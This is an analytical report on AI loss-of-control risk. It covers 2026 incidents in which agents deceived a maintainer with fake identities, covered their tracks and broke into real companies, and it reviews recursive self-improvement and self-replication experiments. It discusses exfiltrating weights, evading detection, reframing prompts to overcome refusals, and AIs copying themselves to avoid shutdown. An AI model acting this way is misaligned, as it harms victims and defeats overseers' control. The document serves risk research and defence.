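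In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly objected to the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

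There were signs of both concealment and coordination. Anthropic did not find these signs in its own four incidents, although one involved the same model. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going beyond its limits, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

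The agents had permission to use the internet and none tried to leave the sandbox, so this was not an escape. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considered several cases close calls because only an alert person had stopped the agent.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

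Some observers think these incidents show more about the tests than about the AIs. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argued that security basics from three decades ago still decide the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the testing supply chain. A few commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

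There is good evidence for the sceptical view, apart from the publicity stunt. The break-ins in Irregular's tests would not have happened if the environments had been offline. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but was not using it on the tests in which agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before that break-in. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

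A badly built test can explain how a model reached a real company, but not why some models carried on after signs that the company was real while others stopped. In the incident that OpenAI called a "warning shot", the agents got out of a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, through flaws that nobody knew about. The instruction to hack can't be the whole explanation either, because that incident began with a spreadsheet and a missing file.

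The dispute matters less for step 1 of the chain than it may seem, because a failure rate includes losses of control caused by carelessness, such as a contractor setting up a server badly. These controllers are among the richest and most experienced in the world, so a thousand ordinary ones might well make more such mistakes. The sceptical view is more reassuring about the future, since disconnecting a test from the internet is much easier than stopping a model from acting recklessly.

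### Why the incidents give no clean rate

Even where somebody has counted the runs, the rate depends on which runs go into the count:

| Runs counted | Runs with an incident | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| All AISI runs of the exercise | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search of its security tests | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

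Anthropic's wider search included training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking, which is why its rate is so low. AISI counted unauthorised actions whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. It isn't clear how many failures to count in OpenAI's case, because the 700 attackers were copies of a few models that influenced each other through one message board. All these rates are per run, not per controller.

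The list of incidents is probably incomplete, because disclosure is mostly voluntary. Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Victims also can't report break-ins they don't notice, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected theirs. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, which would at least make the count more complete.

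The test conditions bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Developers had switched off safeguards and told the models to attack something, so incidents were probably far more common than they would be in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing, but it warned that agents with privileged access inside AI companies could cause harm without anyone misusing them, and such agents don't always run behind the safeguards that protect the public.

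The small number of developers makes any estimate very uncertain. Suppose that ten developers have each run sufficiently capable agents for two years, and count only the OpenAI incident. If the failure rate were one in a thousand per year, the chance of seeing at least one failure in those 20 developer-years would be about 2%. One failure in 20 developer-years suggests a rate of 5% per year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If Irregular's error counts as a second failure, a rate of one in a thousand looks even less likely. So the illustrative rate is probably too low for minor losses of control at leading developers, but there is too little data to tell by how much.

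### From minor to catastrophic losses of control

The same conclusion does not follow for catastrophic losses of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale with three levels. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to end. A "bounded" loss of control does severe harm, but people can still end it without much difficulty. A "strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to end. The 2026 incidents belong near the bottom of this scale, and there is no known case of a strict loss of control.

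If no strict losses of control occurred in the same 20 developer-years, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 14% per year. That range includes both one in a thousand and one in a million.

Nobody knows what share of minor incidents will turn into disasters, and the share would change as AIs change, so the rate of disasters can't be calculated from the rate of minor incidents. To get from a break-in to a catastrophe, an AI would have to copy itself out, find hardware and avoid people who were looking for it, and none of the incidents tested those abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also easy to spot for anyone who looked, because they left thousands of messages on a server OpenAI ran and wrote their plans in readable text. An AI trying to avoid attention might cause no minor incidents before a major one. But minor incidents also lead developers to fix things,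 as OpenAI did when it quarantined the research model's weights and put its largest planned training run on hold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July of the same summer posed a low risk of leading to catastrophe by automating research. It adds that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR was right, frequent minor losses of control can coexist with a low risk of catastrophe, at least for a time.

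### Evidence from experiments

Another way to approach the risk of catastrophe is to ask whether AIs have the properties that would make them hard to control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies of eight such properties. They asked three questions about each study:

- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the property it is meant to measure? A model that appears to deceive someone may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.
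- **Content validity:** does the test cover the whole property or only a small part of it?
- **External validity:** would the result carry over from the laboratory to real use?

Three of the researchers independently rated each study and settled differences by majority vote. They then combined the ratings with the direction of the results to give each property a verdict, from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible". They used "speculative" when the evidence was too weak or mixed to point either way.

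Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, including several independent demonstrations that models can pretend to share their developers' goals or scheme against them. Two studies of reward hacking agreed with each other. The other four properties were agency (the ability to pursue complex goals independently), persuasion, self-preservation, and goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a different goal from the one its developers intended.

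Autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself without help, was rated "speculative" because the only two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was rated "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could have changed that to "weakly plausible".

The overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues stressed that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it does not give a failure rate. The verdict is weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, not because they found that AIs lacked the properties. No study had high external validity, and for the most dangerous properties it may be impossible to achieve responsibly, since researchers should not let an AI escape to test whether it can. The studies selected probably also favoured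 striking positive results, which attract more attention, so a more representative sample might have led to a weaker verdict.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models in the 2026 incidents. Those incidents provide some of the real-world evidence that the experiments lacked. The Hugging Face attack was large-scale reward hacking against a real company, and in AISI's test Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people without being instructed to. The evidence on situational awareness is still mixed, since Gemini recognised real companies and stopped, while Mythos 5 kept explaining away the signs that it was on the real internet. The incidents add very little on self-preservation and autonomous replication, where the evidence still comes almost entirely from experiments.

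## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Step 2 of the chain comes from this argument. None of the AIs in the 2026 incidents showed any sign of being able to overpower other controllers, so the claim depends heavily on whether a rogue AI could become much more capable than it was at first.

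Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that self-improving AI need not cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of something it needs. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort. If the same is true of AI, a machine might take a year to design a better one, which might then take two years to design the next.

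In the modern version of Good's argument, AI improves the software that trains and runs AI, the better software yields more or better AI researchers, and these improve the software again, all on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research group, call the explosive form of this loop a software intelligence explosion. The argument assumes no new chips because the factories that make them take years to build, while software can change in an afternoon. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

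### Once round the loop

Suppose an AI has an idea for improving AI software, such as a better way to choose training data. It tests the idea, usually by training a small model. If the idea works, the AI uses it to train a new full-size model. It then tests the new model, and if that model is a better researcher, the loop starts again.

This speed-up can stall at several points. The AI may run out of good ideas and go on tuning old ones. Experiments may have to wait for chips. Training a large model takes weeks or months, however clever the AI is. Testing works well only where there is a clear score, and a model can get better at tests without getting better at research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's skill at this work is becoming harder to measure. The work can also slow down wherever the AI still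 needs human help or approval.

### When doublings get faster

Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research. Write *S* for the level of the software and *E* for all the research effort so far. By the definition of *r*, and in suitable units:

S = E^r

To double *S*, the researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/r). The same is true of every later doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, and effort per year is proportional to *S*, the researchers also get through twice as much work per year after each doubling. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the time a doubling takes, compared with the last one:

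2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, the factor is 0.89 and the doublings get faster. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about four months, and all ten take 6.3 years. If *r* is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and the doublings get slower. If the first again takes a year, the tenth takes over 14 years, and all ten take 53 years. At the dividing line, *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

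Above that line, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about nine years if *r* is 1.2. This is physically impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, and a lot depends on how far the software improves before then.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues took both to have roughly tripled every year, which gives an *r* of about 1, right on the dividing line. They also collected other estimates of software progress, including one from the research group Epoch AI that software improves tenfold a year when every part of development counts. If research effort triples every year in each case, these estimates imply very different values of *r*:

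| What the estimate covers | Software gain per year | Implied r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Initial training, general estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | the same |
| All of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
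| All of development, Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

The evidence therefore allows anything from a feedback loop that soon dies out to one that keeps accelerating. The estimate that effort triples each year is also partly a guess, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on having AI do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, every value of *r* in the table is too high.

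These estimates also come from a period when humans did most of the research and the supply of chips kept growing, so they may not hold when AI does the research with a fixed supply.

### Experiments need chips

The derivation assumed that doubling *S* doubles research effort. The main objection to a software explosion is that research also needs experiments, which require compute, and adding AI researchers doesn't add compute. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Ten times as many AIs doing research would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and would also need some of those chips to run on.

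To account for this in the formula, suppose that doubling *S* multiplies research effort by only 2^a, where *a* is less than 1 because the experiments don't keep up. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so the loop speeds up only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.2 and *a* is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. With *a* at 0.5, *r* would have to be above 2 for the loop to speed up.

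Estimates of how much chips limit progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a claim by Anthropic that seems to imply researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. The post's own guess is about 5 times, and by its interpretation, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. An attempt to answer a related question, by estimating from data how well researchers can substitute for compute, was inconclusive.

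Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself now. They estimated that it does so if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, equivalent to an *a* of about 0.6 if *r* is 1. The real figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but it also seems to be rising.

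### Making experiments go further

One reply to the objection is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, a set of eight AI research tasks such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two of whom attempted each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

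Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without a similar speedup.

An AI that can predict how an experiment will turn out may not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. A crude baseline is to guess that each score will equal the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

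If AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, this could change the calculation considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the share of simulations in which better choice of experiments alone makes progress speed up without limit rose from 51% to 88%. They called this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. When they added the trend to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustained itself under most plausible assumptions, provided that AI directed every experiment and no research money went to human staff. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop sustained itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. A rogue AI would have no human staff to pay, but it would also have nobody to do the work it was bad at.

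The fixed supply of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms. In the table above, software improves faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements pay off only when developers also use more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping at a point set by the amount of training compute, and capabilities stay there until more chips arrive. Alternatively, developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers with no prospect of more chips might look for and find methods that don't require more compute.

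### Retraining and ceilings

Many improvements have no effect until somebody trains a new model. If each new model took three months to train, there could be no more than four generations a year, even if the research in between took no time.

Retraining time matters more the faster the software is already improving. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the doublings don't get as short as three months until the thirteenth, by which time the software is about 4,000 times better. But if the first doubling took only a month, retraining would be the bottleneck from the start. An AI could shorten retraining by accepting a smaller gain from each generation, since software that is twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time. It could also make improvements that need no retraining, such as faster code for running the model, or better tools.

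Some of these improvements have low ceilings. Code that already gets half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Similarly, if two parts of training each account for half its cost and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that part's cost to nothing would make training only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls on whatever AI is bad at improving.

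They also think acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities, where a computer can quickly check the result, than in broad ones. If so, that would limit what a rogue AI could gain from speeding itself up, since it might get much better at programming without improving much at strategy or dealing with people. But it might also get much better at hacking, where success is easy to check too.

### Progress inside AI companies

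Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the most direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal test results and data on compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

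The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation from these findings puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. But a doubling of speed does not by itself amount to a self-sustaining loop, because Anthropic was still adding chips and staff, and useful new tools can speed up research once without starting a process that keeps speeding up. The assessment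 is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' calculation that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

Anthropic also estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude was in charge of the work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the research and development would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The increase over six months is more striking than the 26% itself, although the remaining work may be harder to hand over.

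Claude's judgement about research has improved too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A person had still started each project and brought it to that point.

### Research without human direction

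An escaped rogue AI would have to do all of this with nobody to set its goals, check its results or rescue it from dead ends. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the most relevant test so far. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading AI conference.

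The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' ideas were close to those of the human authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

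Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Stronger models have come out since, including Opus 5.5, which beat the experts in TasteVal.

But TasteVal gives the model a problem and a way to score its answers, so it doesn't test whether an AI can find a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

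Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of skills in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*. Its six tasks cover most of the work of building an AI agent, from training a language model from scratch to running 28 models on a cluster of computers. Agents had 4 to 12 hours, a minimal starting program and no internet access. Opus 5.5 matched or beat software built by large communities of engineers on all six tasks. Its overall score was 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

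Zhou and colleagues concluded that Opus 5.5 may have the skills needed to take charge of AI development. The results are good evidence that it could rebuild the systems used for AI research without help. But people chose the six goals and how to measure success, and training a small model on four chips for 12 hours is a much smaller task than training a leading one. Together with the rejected papers, this suggests that the main obstacles to unsupervised self-improvement are now choosing the right problems and recognising failure, rather than engineering.

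This obstacle also seems to be shrinking, at least outside AI research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents produced draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

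Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a larger example from September 2026, when about ten thousand agents running an OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. This is strong evidence that AI can produce important new results. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and the work isn't delayed by experiments that need scarce chips.

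An AI still inside its controller's data centre might not need such independence. The company's researchers, believing that the AI was working for them, would keep choosing problems and correcting mistakes, and their ordinary work would make it more capable. The 26% that Claude leads under supervision therefore matters more for such an AI than what agents can do alone. The hard part would be keeping its own goals through all that retraining.

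### The rogue AI's alignment problem

A rogue AI that trains a stronger successor takes the same risk its controller took. The successor could have different goals and be too capable to correct. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. In its account of full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said that whether alignment can be solved is "something we are least certain about", as the news site The Decoder reported. It warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound across generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

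If each successor has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the original goals have a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. Even at 99% per generation, the chance is only 90%. An AI that understood this risk and cared about its goals might not build a successor, or might wait until it could do so safely. Either choice would give controllers more time to find it.

An AI that does AI research would have some ways to speed itself up and still keep its goals. It could run more copies of itself, or improve its tools and the code it runs on, without changing the weights that hold those goals. It could also retrain itself in small steps and compare each new version with the old one. It might find alignment easier than its developers did, because it could train the new version on its own answers and would have only itself to satisfy. But it may not know its own goals well enough to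 check whether a successor shares them, and a successor might fake good behavior in tests for the same reasons an AI might deceive its human developers.

Not every rogue AI would be so careful. The models in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to pass a test, and some of them explained away clear evidence that they were doing harm. An AI like that might train a successor to help with its task without considering what goals the successor would have. A more far-sighted AI might still take that risk if it expected its controller to shut it down soon, much as a company may cut corners on safety when it expects a competitor to overtake it.

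If the gamble failed, people would not necessarily be safer. A successor that rejected the rogue AI's goals would probably not adopt the controller's goals instead, so the result would be a more capable rogue AI with different aims. The alignment problem protects people only if it deters a rogue AI from improving itself or slows it down. Controllers that use AI to build its own successors also face this problem with every generation, and the faster they go, the less time they have to notice that a model's goals have changed. Self-improvement could therefore raise the failure rate at step 1 as well as make a rogue AI more dangerous.

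## How an AI could copy itself beyond its controller's reach

A controller can switch off an AI that is improving itself inside the controller's data centre, but not a copy that has escaped.

An AI agent consists of a model's weights and a *harness*, a much smaller program that passes instructions to the model and carries out its commands. To escape, the agent has to reach outside systems, obtain a copy of its weights, move the copy out, find hardware that can run it, and start it with a working harness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached outside systems, but there is no sign that they took their own weights.

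### What stands in the way

Developers can keep an AI away from outside systems by running it on computers with no internet connection. The incidents of 2026 show that this barrier sometimes fails, even at leading companies. But an AI that can send commands over a connection may not be able to use it to send out a huge file unnoticed.

A language model can't normally read its own weights, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, so an AI that tries to copy itself has to get into the computer that stores them. Agents that use a leading model typically run their commands on one machine and send requests to the model on another, so an agent could fully control the first machine and still have no access to the weights. The developer can also encrypt the weights and limit which staff and programs may open them.

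The size of the weights makes them hard to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up about a terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. Transferring it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than two hours. A developer can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. At one megabyte per second, it would take eleven and a half days, which gives anyone watching the traffic plenty of time to notice.

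The copy also needs suitable hardware. A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory of the chips. The high-end Nvidia chips in most of the experiments below have 80 gigabytes each, so a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 of them. Some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. At one byte per parameter, the requirements grow like this:

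| Parameters | Size of the weights | Transfer at one gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 63 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Newer chips have more memory, and storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the model's size, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. But the chips also need fast connections to each other, so 63 chips scattered across the internet would be far less useful than 63 in one data centre.

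Finally, the AI has to start the copy, which means installing compatible software, adapting it to unfamiliar hardware and fixing whatever goes wrong, without the engineers who normally do this work.

### Early tests

The first experiments tested little beyond the last step of self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. (70B means 70 billion parameters.) They told each model to replicate itself on the machine where it was already running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the AI suspected a conflict between two programs and shut down the one running its own model.

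In March 2025, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models ten times each. The AI now had to log in to a service that would create a new virtual computer for it, transfer its weights and harness there, notice that some necessary software was missing, and get the copy to answer messages. Eleven models managed this at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%.

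But the researchers had supplied the login details, and the new virtual computer was on the same physical server, with a free chip available. So the AI didn't have to get past any security or find hardware. In a separate scenario, an AI with an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself without being told to.

RepliBench (Black and colleagues at AISI, 2025) splits replication into separate skills in four groups: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up on new compute, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

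Separate scores like these can make an AI look closer to escape than it is. If each of four stages succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time, and an AI caught at one stage may not get a second try.

Pan and colleagues' 2025 study and RepliBench, whose apparent disagreement led Uuk and colleagues to their "speculative" rating, don't really contradict each other. Pan and colleagues tested the whole copying process under easy conditions, while RepliBench tested a wider range of skills one at a time.

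Both are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. Air and colleagues report that success on replication tasks, as measured by AISI, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026) describes a test whose instructions did not mention copying. Each agent was told to provide a service on a cluster of computers and keep it available, while an automated process kept shutting down the service's running copies to save resources. Adding more copies to the same service did not help, because the process removed those too. The agent had to set up a separate service that the process did not target.

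Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 launched new copies at least some of the time, but only seven set up a separate service that lasted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20%, and in 80% it tried to run more copies than the researchers considered reasonable. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. The agents already had permission to use the cluster and everything stayed on it, so none of them escaped. But the results show that an ordinary instruction to keep something running can lead an AI to copy itself.

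### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research removed the biggest shortcut in the earlier tests, which was giving the AI a login for the target computer. The AI now had to find a flaw in a web application on that computer, exploit it to get login details, transfer a model's weights and harness, and start a copy that answered requests.

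| Model making the copy | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% | 7% |
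| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% | 27% |

Refusals lowered some of these rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 62%. The rates that exclude refusals better measure what the models can do if they try, and Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could overcome a refusal.

The Claude models rarely had trouble breaking in. Opus 4.5 took over the target in every run where it didn't refuse, and it started the software for running the new model in 26 of 37 runs, but only six copies answered a request. Three months later, Opus 4.6 got 29 of 36 copies working. The improvement came almost entirely from better installation.

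The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into an easy target and install a model whose weights it can already access. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could get its own weights out of Anthropic. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but those weights were already on the machine they were using.

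The Palisade researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and gave it one prompt. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy there. That copy broke into the third machine, and the copy installed there broke into the fourth. Each target had a different kind of security flaw. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without any human help, and then the researchers ended the experiment.

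That chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but it was unreliable in a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, where the success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The researchers started each later hop from a saved copy that already worked, so if the hops are independent, the chance of completing all three in a row is about one in a thousand. An AI that could keep trying would have better odds, as long as its failed attempts didn't give it away.

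The targets were also very easy. Each had a single simple flaw, none had the defensive software companies normally use, and the login details were stored in the application. The prompt named the target, so the AI didn't have to search the internet for one. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a real company with even moderate monitoring. But Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of the researchers, thinks we are rapidly approaching a time when nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

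Air and colleagues concede most of the criticism. They think the main real-world obstacle would be finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and are easy to break into. Few servers meet all three conditions.

A company might not detect the copying in time to stop it. The AI transferred about 119 gigabytes to make each copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which is noticeable, but companies that work with AI routinely move files that large. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the cited median time for a company to detect an intrusion is 10 days.

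### Spreading with less hardware

Two later experiments suggest ways around the shortage of suitable chips. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next) that used an open-weight model able to fit on one high-end chip. When the worm took over a computer with such a chip, it installed a copy of the model. On other computers, it installed only the harness, which sent its prompts to a model on another infected computer. This let the worm spread even to simple internet-connected devices.

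The worm ran 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average it took full control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20 of them. It also read published descriptions of three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them, which a worm with a fixed set of attacks can't do.

As in the Palisade tests, people had done some of the hard work. Every machine had a known type of flaw, and the researchers had written a harness that compensated for the small model's weaknesses. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) gives success rates of about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying, with ready-made tools for the last stage. The overall success rate is therefore about 37%. The worm didn't try to hide, so the results don't show how long it would survive if people were looking for it.

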